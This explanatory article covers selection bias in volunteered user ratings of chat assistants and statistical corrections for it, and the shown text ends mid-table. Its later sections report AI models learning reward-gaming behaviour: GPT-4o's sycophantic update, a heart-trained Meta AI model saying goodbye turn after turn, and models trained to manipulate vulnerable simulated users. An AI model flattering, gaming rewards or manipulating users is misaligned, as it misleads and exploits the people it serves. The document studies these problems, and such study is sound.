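# Missing-not-at-random user feedback and propensity corrections for learning from deployment logs

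## What is missing when only a few users rate a reply?

Products such as ChatGPT and Claude put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply, but only a small minority of users press them. The companies treat these ratings as evidence of how well the assistant is doing. Such feedback is *missing not at random* when a user's chance of giving it depends on what it would have been, for instance because annoyed users press a button more readily than contented ones. The average of the ratings received then misstates the overall quality of the replies, and a model trained on those ratings can learn the same error. Statisticians have long known this problem from surveys, where people with high incomes may be more likely to skip the income question. Researchers on recommender systems know it from film ratings, since viewers mostly rate films they chose to watch.

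### What a deployment log holds

A deployment log records real conversations with a released system. For each reply, it contains the user's message, the earlier conversation, the text of the reply, and details such as the time, language and model version. It also contains traces of what the user did next, some of which are feedback.

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes ChatGPT's feedback controls in May 2023. Users could click thumbs up or thumbs down, and either one opened a text box for comments. Users who had requested a second attempt could also rate it as better, worse or the same. Claude and Google's chatbot had similar controls. Social products add emoji. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists the signals that Meta tried for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, including a heart, thumbs up or down, written comments,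 and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes.

Copying is another form of feedback, but it is harder to interpret. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that users may copy a good answer to a factual question into a document but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, even one they enjoyed. They treat a copy as evidence that the user both liked the reply and was inclined to act on it, neither of which is observed directly. If there is no copy, we can't tell whether either condition was met. Silence in general, by far the most common entry in the log, is similarly ambiguous because the user may have got what they needed and left, given up, or never noticed the buttons.

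### How a reward model learns from the log

A reward model is trained to score how good a reply is, and its scores are used to train the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company prompts the language model to write replies, rates them according to its reward signals, and updates the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

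The usual raw material for a reward model is the judgment of paid annotators, who look at two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Training pushes the score of the winner above the score of the loser. Logs mostly lack such pairs, so developers turn the task into classification. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this for the Meta AI chatbot with its heart-shaped "Love" reaction. They assembled a million examples, each consisting of up to ten turns of conversation, the latest message, the reply and a label *s*, which was 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. Hearts were so rare that the team over-sampled them until they made up a tenth of the set. They then took a small Llama 3 model, replaced its output layer with one that returns a single probability *p*, and trained it to minimise the cross-entropy loss

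−[*s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is small when *p* is near 1 for replies that earned a heart and near 0 for the rest. The resulting score ranks replies by how likely they are to earn a heart. That is a different thing from how likely they are to satisfy, because a satisfied user who sends no heart enters the training set as a 0.

Companies differ in how much they rely on such signals. Nie and colleagues trained classifiers for most of their signals but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two to help choose training examples: whether the user continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs up. Annotators' preferences remained the main reward. OpenAI used user feedback more directly in an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, by adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It released the update on 25 April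 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI thinks the user feedback probably contributed.

### How small the rated share is

The best-documented rating rate comes from Cider Chat, Google's coding assistant for its own developers. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) sampled 372 regular users and analysed nine weeks of their logs from March to May 2025. Users gave a thumbs up or down to roughly 200 of about 36,000 turns (0.6%). These ratings came from about 120 conversations, 2% of the total. On Meta AI, users give a heart to about 0.1% of the assistant's messages, according to Han and colleagues.

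Another figure, 1–3%, appears in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), which takes it from earlier work. This is the share of users who have rated at least one reply, so it is a poor guide to the share of replies that get rated. Users also seldom praise an assistant in words. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that positive feedback made up 1.25% of user messages in the conversations it examined, and attributes the low rate to satisfied users often just ending the conversation.

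Having ratings from only a small share of users is not a problem in itself. Pollsters can learn about millions of people from a thousand, provided the thousand are chosen at random. But users decide for themselves whether to click thumbs up or thumbs down, so their ratings are not a random sample.

### Notation, and three ways for a rating to be missing

*X* stands for the recorded facts about a reply, including the message, the text of the reply, the language and the device. *Y* is the user's true satisfaction, 1 if the user would call the reply satisfactory and 0 if not, even if the user never rates it. *R* is the feedback indicator, 1 if the user rated the reply and 0 if not. The log contains *X* and *R* for every reply, but *Y* only where *R* = 1.

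For simplicity, suppose that users who rate do so honestly, so a thumbs up means *Y* = 1 and a thumbs down means *Y* = 0. Even honest ratings measure satisfaction rather than correctness. As Nam and colleagues note, a user may be happy with a subtly wrong answer and frustrated by a right one, and no correction for missing ratings fixes that.

The *feedback propensity*, written P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*), is the probability that a user gives feedback on a reply. The standard classification of missing data, which goes back to Donald Rubin's 1976 paper "Inference and Missing Data", sorts cases by what this probability depends on.

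Ratings are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) if the probability of observing a rating doesn't depend on *X* or *Y*: P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*R* = 1). For example, if a chat app made everyone rate every reply and a storage fault then deleted nine in ten ratings at random, the remaining ratings would be a random sample, and their average would differ from the full average only by chance.

Ratings are *missing at random* (MAR) if the propensity can depend on the recorded facts but, given those facts, does not depend on satisfaction: P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*R* = 1 | *X*). Suppose a chat product shows its thumbs buttons on desktop but hides them behind a long press on phones. Users rate 3% of replies on desktop and 1% on phones, and on each device happy and unhappy users are equally likely to rate. Half the traffic comes from each device, and the assistant satisfies 70% of desktop users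 and 90% of phone users. The true average is 80%, but desktop ratings outnumber phone ratings three to one, so the raw average is 75%. Since the log records the device, an analyst can recover the 80% by averaging the ratings for each device separately and giving the two averages equal weight.

Ratings are *missing not at random* (MNAR) if the propensity depends on *Y* even after accounting for *X*. For example, suppose two people with the same kind of phone ask the same question and get the same reply. The reply solves the first person's problem, so she closes the app without rating it, but it doesn't give the second person what he wanted, so he presses thumbs down. Only the rating distinguishes them in the log, and hers is missing because she was satisfied. Statisticians also call this case *non-ignorable*, because the analysis has to include the process that produced the ratings.

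Whether ratings are MAR or MNAR depends on what *X* contains. Suppose unhappy users rate more often only because most of them are programmers, and programmers rate more often than other users. The ratings are then MAR if *X* includes the topic of each conversation and MNAR if it does not. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, make a MAR assumption for their simplest estimator. They sort conversations into topics and assume that, within a topic, whether a user rates is unrelated to whether the reply was good. They call this assumption strong, and their preferred model relaxes it.

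### A running example

In a hypothetical log of 10,000 replies, 80% are satisfactory. Satisfied users rate their replies 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 5%, and no recorded variable explains the difference.

| | Replies | Rated | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (*Y* = 1) | 8,000 | 80 | 7,920 |
| Dissatisfied (*Y* = 0) | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 |
| All | 10,000 | 180 | 9,820 |

The log shows 80 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down, so 44% of the ratings are positive, while the true share is 80%. An analyst can see the ratings column and the totals in the bottom row, but not how the 9,820 unrated replies split between positive and negative.

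The size of the error follows from a short formula. Write *q* for the true share of satisfactory replies and κ for the *rate ratio*, the feedback propensity of dissatisfied users divided by that of satisfied users, here 5. Then

share of positive ratings = *q* / (*q* + κ(1 − *q*)) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 5 × 0.2) = 0.44.

The share of thumbs up among ratings does not depend on the number of replies, and it depends on the two rating rates only through their ratio. If a brighter button made everyone rate twice as often, the log would show 160 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, and the share would still be 44%.

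More data makes the wrong answer look more precise. With 180 ratings, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 52%. With 10 million replies and 180,000 ratings, it runs from 44.2% to 44.7%, but the true satisfaction rate is still 80%. Averaging the satisfaction of just two users picked at random would give a smaller root-mean-square error (about 28 percentage points) than averaging all 180,000 volunteered ratings (about 36).

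The rates in the example are invented, but gaps of similar size appear in the literature. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system whose measured quality was 34% in raw feedback and 83% after correction. The 83% is an estimate from an earlier publication of the same method, so the figures illustrate how large a correction can be but don't establish how large the error was.

Volunteered feedback can lean positive or negative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that complaints are common and praise rare in what users type in the later turns of two public collections of chat logs. But in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues sampled 563,612 rated Claude interactions from late 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs up. This is a share of ratings, so it corresponds to the example's 44%, not its 80%. They describe the raters as self-selected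 and suspect that both notably helpful and notably bad interactions are over-represented. Without knowing κ, we can't tell whether the share of all Claude users who were satisfied is higher or lower than 79.8%.

### Two selections, two propensities

A rating is logged only if the system produces the reply and a user rates it. Researchers call the probability of each event a "propensity", which can cause confusion.

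The *logging propensity* is the probability that the deployed system produced or showed a given reply. Suppose an assistant, asked about a tax form, gives a short answer nine times in ten and a long, step-by-step answer otherwise. The log will hold about nine short answers for every long one, however good the long ones are. The operator can in principle know this probability. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it generates, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply. If the operator splits traffic between two models, it chooses the share each one receives.

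Users' behavior determines the feedback propensity, and the operator does not set it. Under MNAR, it depends on what the user thought of the reply, which the log does not record when the user leaves no rating. If the tax question gets a long answer 10% of the time and users rate 5% of the replies they dislike, then the chance that the question gets a long answer and that a user who dislikes it rates it is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%.

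Correcting for the logging propensity does not correct for the feedback propensity. In the running example, the question is about the 10,000 replies the system gave, and an analyst could know every logging propensity exactly and still get 44%. Logging propensities matter when estimating how a different assistant would have done, such as one that gives the long answer more often.

### What the ratings are meant to estimate

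How much harm selective feedback does depends on the target. If the target is average quality, which is 80% in the example, the whole 36-point gap is error.

Ratings are also used to compare two models. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs, among other measures. An error common to both models matters less here. If κ is 5 for both, and the new model satisfies 85% of users where the old one satisfied 80%, the share of positive ratings rises from 44% to 53%. The direction is right, but a gain of 5 points looks like 9. If the new model also satisfies 80% of users but has a softer manner, so that dissatisfied users rate 4% of the time instead of 5%, its share of positive ratings is 50%, and it wrongly appears to be an improvement.

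The hardest target to estimate is a score for each reply, P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), which a reward model has to supply. A single value of κ may not be enough for this, because users' rating habits can differ between kinds of reply. Han and colleagues found that hearts were most common in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, where users often sent one to end a conversation warmly. A developer whose code now runs may be just as satisfied but send nothing.

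## When does selective feedback distort a reward model?

A reward model has to rank replies correctly, and it can do this even when the average rating is as badly wrong as the 44% in the running example. If selective feedback understates the quality of every reply in the same way, the best reply still scores highest. The ranking can go wrong when feedback understates some replies more than others.

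### The odds of a thumbs up

The size of the error is easiest to see in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A reply that satisfies 80% of users has 4 to 1 odds of satisfying a user.

For a reply with recorded facts *x*, let *q*(*x*) be the share of users it would satisfy. Satisfied users rate it with probability *a*(*x*), and dissatisfied users with probability κ(*x*) times *a*(*x*). Of all the users who see the reply, a fraction *q*(*x*)*a*(*x*) press thumbs up and a fraction (1 − *q*(*x*))κ(*x*)*a*(*x*) press thumbs down. Dividing the first by the second gives

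odds of a thumbs up among ratings = [*q*(*x*) / (1 − *q*(*x*))] / κ(*x*),

which is the true odds divided by the rate ratio. In the running example this is 4/5 = 0.8, or 44%. In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

log odds among ratings = true log odds − log κ(*x*).

A logistic reward model gives each reply a score that estimates the log odds of a thumbs up. If developers train it only on rated replies, it learns the right-hand side of this equation, given enough data and a flexible enough model. If κ is 5 for every reply, every score is too low by log 5, about 1.6, but the differences between scores are correct. For example, if three replies would satisfy 95%, 80% and 50% of users, thumbs up make up 79%, 44% and 17% of their ratings, which are too low but in the right order.

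This works even if users rate some kinds of reply more often than others, because *a*(*x*) cancels. Suppose dissatisfied and satisfied users rate coding answers at 10% and 2%, and poems at 1% and 0.2%. The log will hold far more ratings of code, but κ is 5 for both. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, give a general form of this condition. In its simplest version, the probability of observing a record must be the product of two factors, one depending on the recorded facts and the other on the outcome. They point out that the odds ratios can then be right even if the data are missing not at random.

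The result applies to log odds. If developers use the predicted probability as the reward instead, a constant κ still preserves the order of the replies but changes the gaps between them. The 15-point gap between the first two replies above becomes 35 points, while the 30-point gap between the second and third becomes 28. Training would then give too much weight to small improvements in good replies.

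### The same result in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have relied on this property for decades. To study a rare disease, they often recruit people who have it and a comparison group who don't, then compare the two groups' past exposures. In these case-control studies, sick people make up a far larger share of the participants than of the population, much as dissatisfied users make up a far larger share of the ratings than of the traffic.

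According to Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000), in *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling*, J. A. Anderson discovered in 1972 that researchers can fit an ordinary logistic regression to case-control data as if they had not selected people by disease. Anderson's proof covered only discrete explanatory variables, a restriction that Prentice and Pyke (1979) removed in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*. The regression correctly estimates the coefficients, which describe how much each exposure changes the log odds of disease, but not the constant term, which case-control data alone cannot determine.

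The over-sampling that Han and colleagues used for the Meta AI chatbot is case-control sampling of this kind. Raising hearts from 0.1% of messages to 10% of the training set multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every reply, which adds 4.7 to every score and does not change the ranking of replies. The team knows the factor, so it could subtract the 4.7.

A case-control study is biased if recruitment depends on disease and exposure together, for instance if smokers with lung cancer are more willing to take part than non-smokers with lung cancer. Deployment logs can have the same problem, because users choose whether to give feedback and nothing makes κ the same for every reply.

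We should expect κ to vary partly because dissatisfaction comes in degrees. Suppose two replies each disappoint 20% of users, but one is a little vague and the other deletes a file. Satisfied users might rate 1% of the time, mildly disappointed users 2% and furious users 10%, which makes κ 2 for the vague reply and 10 for the destructive one. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* examines this problem in a medical setting. The bias was very small when the chance of observing a record depended only weakly on the underlying outcome, but grew as the dependence strengthened and as more data went missing. In chat logs, over 99% of ratings can be missing. A developer may mind this distortion less than others, since it lowers the score of the reply that did more damage.

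### Replies that discourage complaints

Suppose an assistant can answer in a plain style or an agreeable one, and each satisfies 80% of users. Satisfied users rate 1% of replies in either style. Dissatisfied users rate 5% of plain replies but only 1% of agreeable ones, because the agreeable replies are so warm and apologetic. The last column of the table shows an agreeable style that also satisfies far fewer users.

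| | Plain | Agreeable | Agreeable but worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Satisfactory | 8,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Thumbs up | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Thumbs down | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Positive share of ratings | 44% | 80% | 50% |

A reward model trained on these ratings scores the agreeable style 1.6 higher than the plain one, although users are equally happy with both. It also scores the worse style above the plain one. An agreeable style scores below a plain style that satisfies 80% of users only if it satisfies fewer than 44%. Collecting more ratings does not correct these scores, just as it does not correct the average.

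The 1% is an assumption, but people do report good and bad experiences at different rates in other settings. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* studies trading sites where buyers and sellers can rate each other. It warns that traders' differing tendency to report different outcomes, which it calls "reporting bias", can severely distort the public record of how trades went. Developers may also train an assistant to maximise the predicted rating of each message, which a seller on a trading site presumably isn't trying to do.

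### Differences between topics

Selective feedback can make a reward model favor one topic over another even when users are equally satisfied with both. Suppose an assistant satisfies 80% of users who ask about code and 80% of those who ask about travel. Dissatisfied users are five times as likely as satisfied ones to leave feedback on code (κ = 5), but equally likely to leave it on travel (κ = 1). Then 44% of the code feedback and 80% of the travel feedback is positive, and the reward model scores travel replies higher.

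This difference between topics does less harm than a difference between styles, because an assistant chooses among replies to a given message. Every candidate answer to a coding question loses the same 1.6, so the best candidate still scores highest. Bartlett and colleagues give the epidemiological version of this result. When missingness depends on the outcome and a background factor, the coefficient for the exposure is still estimated correctly, but the constant and the coefficient for the background factor are not. Here the topic is the background factor and the style of the reply is the exposure. Reward models trained on pairs of replies have a similar property. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note that adding any function of the user's message to the reward leaves the predicted result of every comparison unchanged.

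The error matters once developers compare scores across messages. An analyst looking for weak areas would send engineers to fix the coding answers, even though they are no worse than the travel ones. Score thresholds can cause a similar problem. To build training data for Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues generate several replies to each message and keep the best one only if its score clears a fixed threshold. If the score were learned from the thumbs above, this rule would discard good coding examples and keep travel ones. Their main reward comes from annotators, so they don't face this exact problem. But they found that average scores were an unreliable guide to which messages were hard, and often reflected things like conversation length.

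Differences between topics can also affect the choice between replies, because the assistant partly chooses the topic. For example, if a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and mentions having had a bad day, the assistant can supply the formula or start a consoling chat. A reward model can also confuse features of the message with features of the reply. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated labellers who cared either about helpfulness or about harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of message, all three reward models they tested did little better than chance (under 55% accuracy) at predicting a group's preferences on the other group's messages. Accuracy improved as they mixed the messages. Their experiment had no missing ratings, but topic and user type are similarly confounded in a log where programmers ask the coding questions and also complain the most.

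### Why training enlarges the error

A reward model with a modest average error can do a lot of damage once developers train an assistant against it. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known solution to an idealised version of this problem:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score),

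where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Putting in the score learned from selective ratings gives

new probability ∝ old probability × (true odds)^β × κ^(−β).

If κ is the same for all replies to a message, the last factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If κ differs between replies, each reply gains or loses probability according to how readily dissatisfied users report that reply, and the effect grows exponentially with β.

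Suppose the starting model uses the agreeable style 10% of the time and the two styles are equally satisfying. Training multiplies the odds of the agreeable style by 5^β, so its share rises to 36% at β = 1, 74% at β = 2 and 93% at β = 3, while user satisfaction stays the same. The error in each reply's score does not change, but at β = 2 and β = 3 most replies are in the style that the reward model overrates. A check on replies from the original log would have understated the problem, since only a tenth of them were agreeable.

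The worse agreeable style satisfies only 50% of users, but training at β = 2 on the score learned from ratings raises its share from 10% to 15%. This lowers average satisfaction from 77% to about 76%, and harder training lowers it further. At the same β, a correct score would cut the style's share to under 1%.

Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when that behaviour is positively correlated with the exponential term in the formula across the starting model's replies. They tested this on sycophancy, defined as agreement with a user's false belief. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question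 and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies per question grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to what raters prefer, but the mathematics of amplification is the same if the bias comes from which users don't give feedback.

The heart-based reward at Meta AI shows amplification in a live product. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. They trained two versions of the assistant, one with a moderate weight on the heart score and one with an aggressive weight. "Bye" appeared in 0.72% of the baseline model's replies, 2.0% of the moderate version's and 2.8% of the aggressive version's. The aggressive version got 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn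 to users who had typed gibberish. A contented user in mid-conversation probably types the next message instead of giving a heart, so hearts favour farewells even when earlier replies were just as good. Some users may also simply like a warm goodbye.

Flawed feedback can distort training even when it comes from few users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The manipulation would barely show up in an average over all users.

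Comparing reward models trained on different data can give some warning of distortion. The twelfth version of Meta's character model beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time according to one trained on internal traffic. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues blame over-optimisation and now try to keep reward-model win rates below 65%. This check works only if the two reward models have different flaws. For example, two models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users chose to give would both overrate a style that discourages complaints.

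### The GPT-4o episode

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of user ratings apparently contributing to a bad result. According to OpenAI, the update combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including improved memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

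The update also passed most checks before launch. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then and released the update.

Two explanations fit this account. Users may like flattery, in which case agreeable replies would have a higher *q* and would win even if every user rated every reply. Or the feedback may be selective, with users dissatisfied with the flattery less likely to press thumbs down, which would give agreeable replies a lower κ. Either would raise the share of thumbs up. OpenAI doesn't say what share of replies users rated, whether dissatisfied users rated agreeable replies less often, or what users who left no rating thought. It also gives no results for the same update trained without the thumbs signal,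 so we can't tell how much that signal contributed.

The test results don't show which explanation is right either. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings would share any selection bias in the reward. Usage patterns include people who never rate, so a clear rise in usage would have favoured the first explanation, but OpenAI reports only that the tests looked positive overall. Ratings from a random sample of users could have distinguished the two explanations, because flattery's advantage would shrink or vanish in that sample if it came from missing ratings.

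OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, describes a different problem. It says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and it promises to revise how the company collects feedback and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A user may enjoy a flattering reply and regret acting on it a month later. Even if every user gave a thumbs up or down, the feedback would record that reply as a success.

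## How do inverse propensity weighting and doubly robust estimation work?

Inverse propensity weighting (IPW), called inverse propensity scoring (IPS) in much of the recommender literature, compensates for uneven rating rates by giving more weight to ratings of the kinds of reply that users seldom rate. If users rate one chat reply in a hundred, each chat rating counts a hundred times, once for itself and 99 times for similar replies that nobody rated. Doubly robust estimation combines these weights with a model that predicts the missing ratings. Both methods can recover the true average when recorded facts explain who rates, but not from the log alone when satisfaction itself affects who rates, as in the running example.

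### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the basic estimator in 1952, for surveys that sample some people with higher probability than others. Suppose a log holds *n* replies, and the user who receives reply *i* rates it with probability π*ᵢ*. The estimate of average satisfaction is

(1/*n*) Σ *Rᵢ* *Yᵢ* / π*ᵢ*.

Unrated replies have *Rᵢ* = 0 and drop out of the sum, so the analyst never needs their missing values.

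The proof that this is right on average takes one line. Treat each user's satisfaction as fixed, so that chance enters only through who rates. *Rᵢ* is 1 with probability π*ᵢ* and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is π*ᵢ*, and the expected value of the estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ π*ᵢ* *Yᵢ* / π*ᵢ* = (1/*n*) Σ *Yᵢ*,

which is the true average. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, give the same proof for film ratings and note that it doesn't require ratings to be independent of one another. If some users rate every reply in a conversation and others rate none, the estimate is still right on average.

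The proof requires every π*ᵢ* to be above zero, a condition called overlap or positivity. This condition fails if, for example, a product's voice mode has no rating buttons, and no weighting of the other ratings can then show what voice users thought.

The analyst also has to know the probabilities. If ratings are missing at random, the analyst can estimate these probabilities with an ordinary classifier, such as a logistic regression, that predicts from *X* whether a user will rate. Wu, Li and colleagues stress in *On the Opportunity of Causal Learning in Recommendation Systems* (2022) that nobody can verify the missing-at-random assumption from the data without an experiment.

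Suppose half of an assistant's traffic is coding and half is chat. The assistant satisfies 60% of coding users and 90% of chat users. Coding users rate 6% of replies, while chat users rate 1%. Within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate.

| | Replies | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Weight | Weighted thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5,000 | 180 | 120 | 16.7 | 3,000 |
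| Chat | 5,000 | 45 | 5 | 100 | 4,500 |
| All | 10,000 | 225 | 125 | | 7,500 |

The raw average is 225 out of 350, or 64%, because coding supplies six-sevenths of the ratings. Weighting gives 7,500 out of 10,000, the true 75%. With only two topics, the analyst could get the same answer by averaging each topic separately, as in the earlier example of desktop and phone users. A propensity model becomes useful when the log records so many facts that most combinations of them contain no ratings.

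### Large weights

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one log. In the two-topic example, chance differences in who rates give the estimate a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, and 90% of the variance comes from the 50 or so chat ratings. If 60 chat users happen to rate instead of 50, and 54 of them press thumbs up, the weighted count is 5,400 satisfied chat users among only 5,000 chat replies, and the overall estimate rises to 84%.

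Self-normalised weighting reduces this problem by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*:

Σ (*Rᵢ* *Yᵢ* / π*ᵢ*) / Σ (*Rᵢ* / π*ᵢ*).

With 60 chat ratings, the weights sum to 11,000, and the estimate is 8,400 / 11,000, or 76%. The extra chat ratings now increase both the top and bottom of the fraction. Across repeated logs, the standard deviation falls from 7 points to 2.8. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, note that this kind of estimate always lies within the range of the observed values, so it can't exceed 100%. It has a small bias, which vanishes as the log grows. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) proposes dividing by a mixture of *n* and the sum of the weights, in proportions determined by the data.

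Estimated propensities can also work better than true ones. If 60 of the 5,000 chat users rate, the propensity estimated from the log is 1.2% instead of the true 1%. Each chat rating then has a weight of 83, and the weighted estimate is 75% again. In a simulation by Schnabel and colleagues, estimated propensities sometimes gave smaller errors than the known ones.

A standard measure of how much precision uneven weights cost is the effective sample size,

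(Σ *wᵢ*)² / Σ *wᵢ*²,

where *wᵢ* is the weight of rating *i*. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) describes it as the number of units that effectively contribute to a weighted sample. If all weights are equal, it is the number of ratings. The 350 ratings in the two-topic example have an effective sample size of 171.

The effective sample size can fall much lower. Suppose the assistant also produces 10,000 replies in a voice mode where users rate one reply in 10,000, and one of these replies gets a rating. That rating has a weight of 10,000, half of the total, so the effective sample size drops to 4. The overall estimate is 87.5% if the voice user pressed thumbs up and 37.5% if they pressed thumbs down.

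*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) adopts the statistician Art Owen's rule of rejecting an estimate if the effective sample size is below 1% of the actual sample size. The voice example narrowly passes, at 4 out of 351. A stricter measure, described in *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026), is the total weight divided by the largest single weight, which is 2 here. Confidence intervals are also unreliable in such cases. The usual ones assume that the estimate roughly follows a bell curve, and *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), a study of banner ad logs, warns that this assumption probably fails when some weights are very large relative to the number of observations.

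The effective sample size can be high even when the ratings miss part of the traffic. There is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 voice replies gets a rating. The effective sample size would then return to about 171, although half of the traffic would have no ratings.

Developers often clip large weights by replacing any weight above a cap *M* with *M*. With self-normalised weights and a cap of 50, the two-topic estimate is 70% and the effective sample size rises from 171 to 270. With a cap of 16.7, all weights are equal and the estimate returns to the raw 64%. Clipping therefore reduces variance but brings back some of the original bias. It needs self-normalisation here, because dividing by *n* with a cap of 50 gives 52.5%, which is worse than no weighting. Schnabel and colleagues find a similar trade-off in their error bound for training, which suggests that overestimating small propensities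 can help if it reduces variance by more than it adds bias.

### Weights in a training loss

The same weights can correct the loss that developers minimise when they train a reward model. Let *eᵢ* be the model's loss on reply *i*, such as the cross-entropy. Developers would like to minimise the average loss over all replies but can compute it only for rated ones. The weighted loss

(1/*n*) Σ *Rᵢ* *eᵢ* / π*ᵢ*

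has the right expected value, by the same proof with *eᵢ* in place of *Yᵢ*. In the two-topic example, a chat rating affects the model six times as much as a coding rating.

Self-normalisation doesn't change which model has the lowest loss here, because the sum of the weights is the same for every candidate model and dividing by it rescales all their losses equally. Clipping does affect which model is chosen, as does a single very large weight. In the voice example, half of the weight in the loss would fall on one user's rating, which a large model could memorise.

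Weighting also matters less for a reward model than for an average. If ratings are missing at random, the users who rate a given kind of reply are a fair sample of everyone who received it, so a flexible model trained on unweighted ratings will learn the right score for each kind, given enough data. Weights help when the model is too simple to fit every kind of reply. Suppose programmers like bulleted lists and chat users don't, but a small reward model can only learn one score for lists. Without weights, it would mostly learn the programmers' preference, since they supply 300 of the 350 ratings. Weights also help when the chance that a user rates a reply depends on a recorded fact that developers leave out of the reward model's input, such as the user's device.

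### The doubly robust estimator

An alternative to weighting is to train a model on the rated replies, use it to predict satisfaction for every reply in the log, and average the predictions. This usually gives a steadier estimate than weighting, but any systematic error in the predictions goes straight into the average. The doubly robust (DR) estimator starts from the predictions and uses the weighted ratings to correct them:

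(1/*n*) Σ [ *m̂*(*Xᵢ*) + *Rᵢ* (*Yᵢ* − *m̂*(*Xᵢ*)) / π̂(*Xᵢ*) ].

Here *m̂*(*X*) is the predicted probability that the user is satisfied, and π̂(*X*) is the estimated feedback propensity. The estimator measures the prediction error on each rated reply and weights it to account for similar replies without ratings.

Statisticians, notably James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao in 1994, developed this method for incomplete data. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) applied it to settings such as advertising, where a log records clicks only for the advertisements the system chose to show. There, the weights correct for the logging propensity, but the algebra is the same.

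To find the error, take all replies with the same recorded facts *X*. Let *q* be the true share of them that satisfy and π their true feedback propensity, and assume that ratings are missing at random. Raters are then satisfied at the same rate *q* as everyone else, so the expected value of one term in the sum is

*m̂* + π (*q* − *m̂*) / π̂.

Subtracting *q* gives the error for this kind of reply:

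(*m̂* − *q*) × (1 − π/π̂).

The bias of the whole estimate is the average of this product over all replies. One factor is the prediction error and the other is the relative error in the propensity. If either factor is zero for every reply, the bias is zero, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. IPW is the special case in which every prediction is zero, so the product becomes −*q* × (1 − π/π̂).

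Suppose the analyst of the two-topic log gets everything slightly wrong.

| | Coding | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| True satisfaction | 60% | 90% |
| Predicted satisfaction | 65% | 80% |
| True feedback propensity | 6% | 1% |
| Estimated feedback propensity | 5% | 1.25% |

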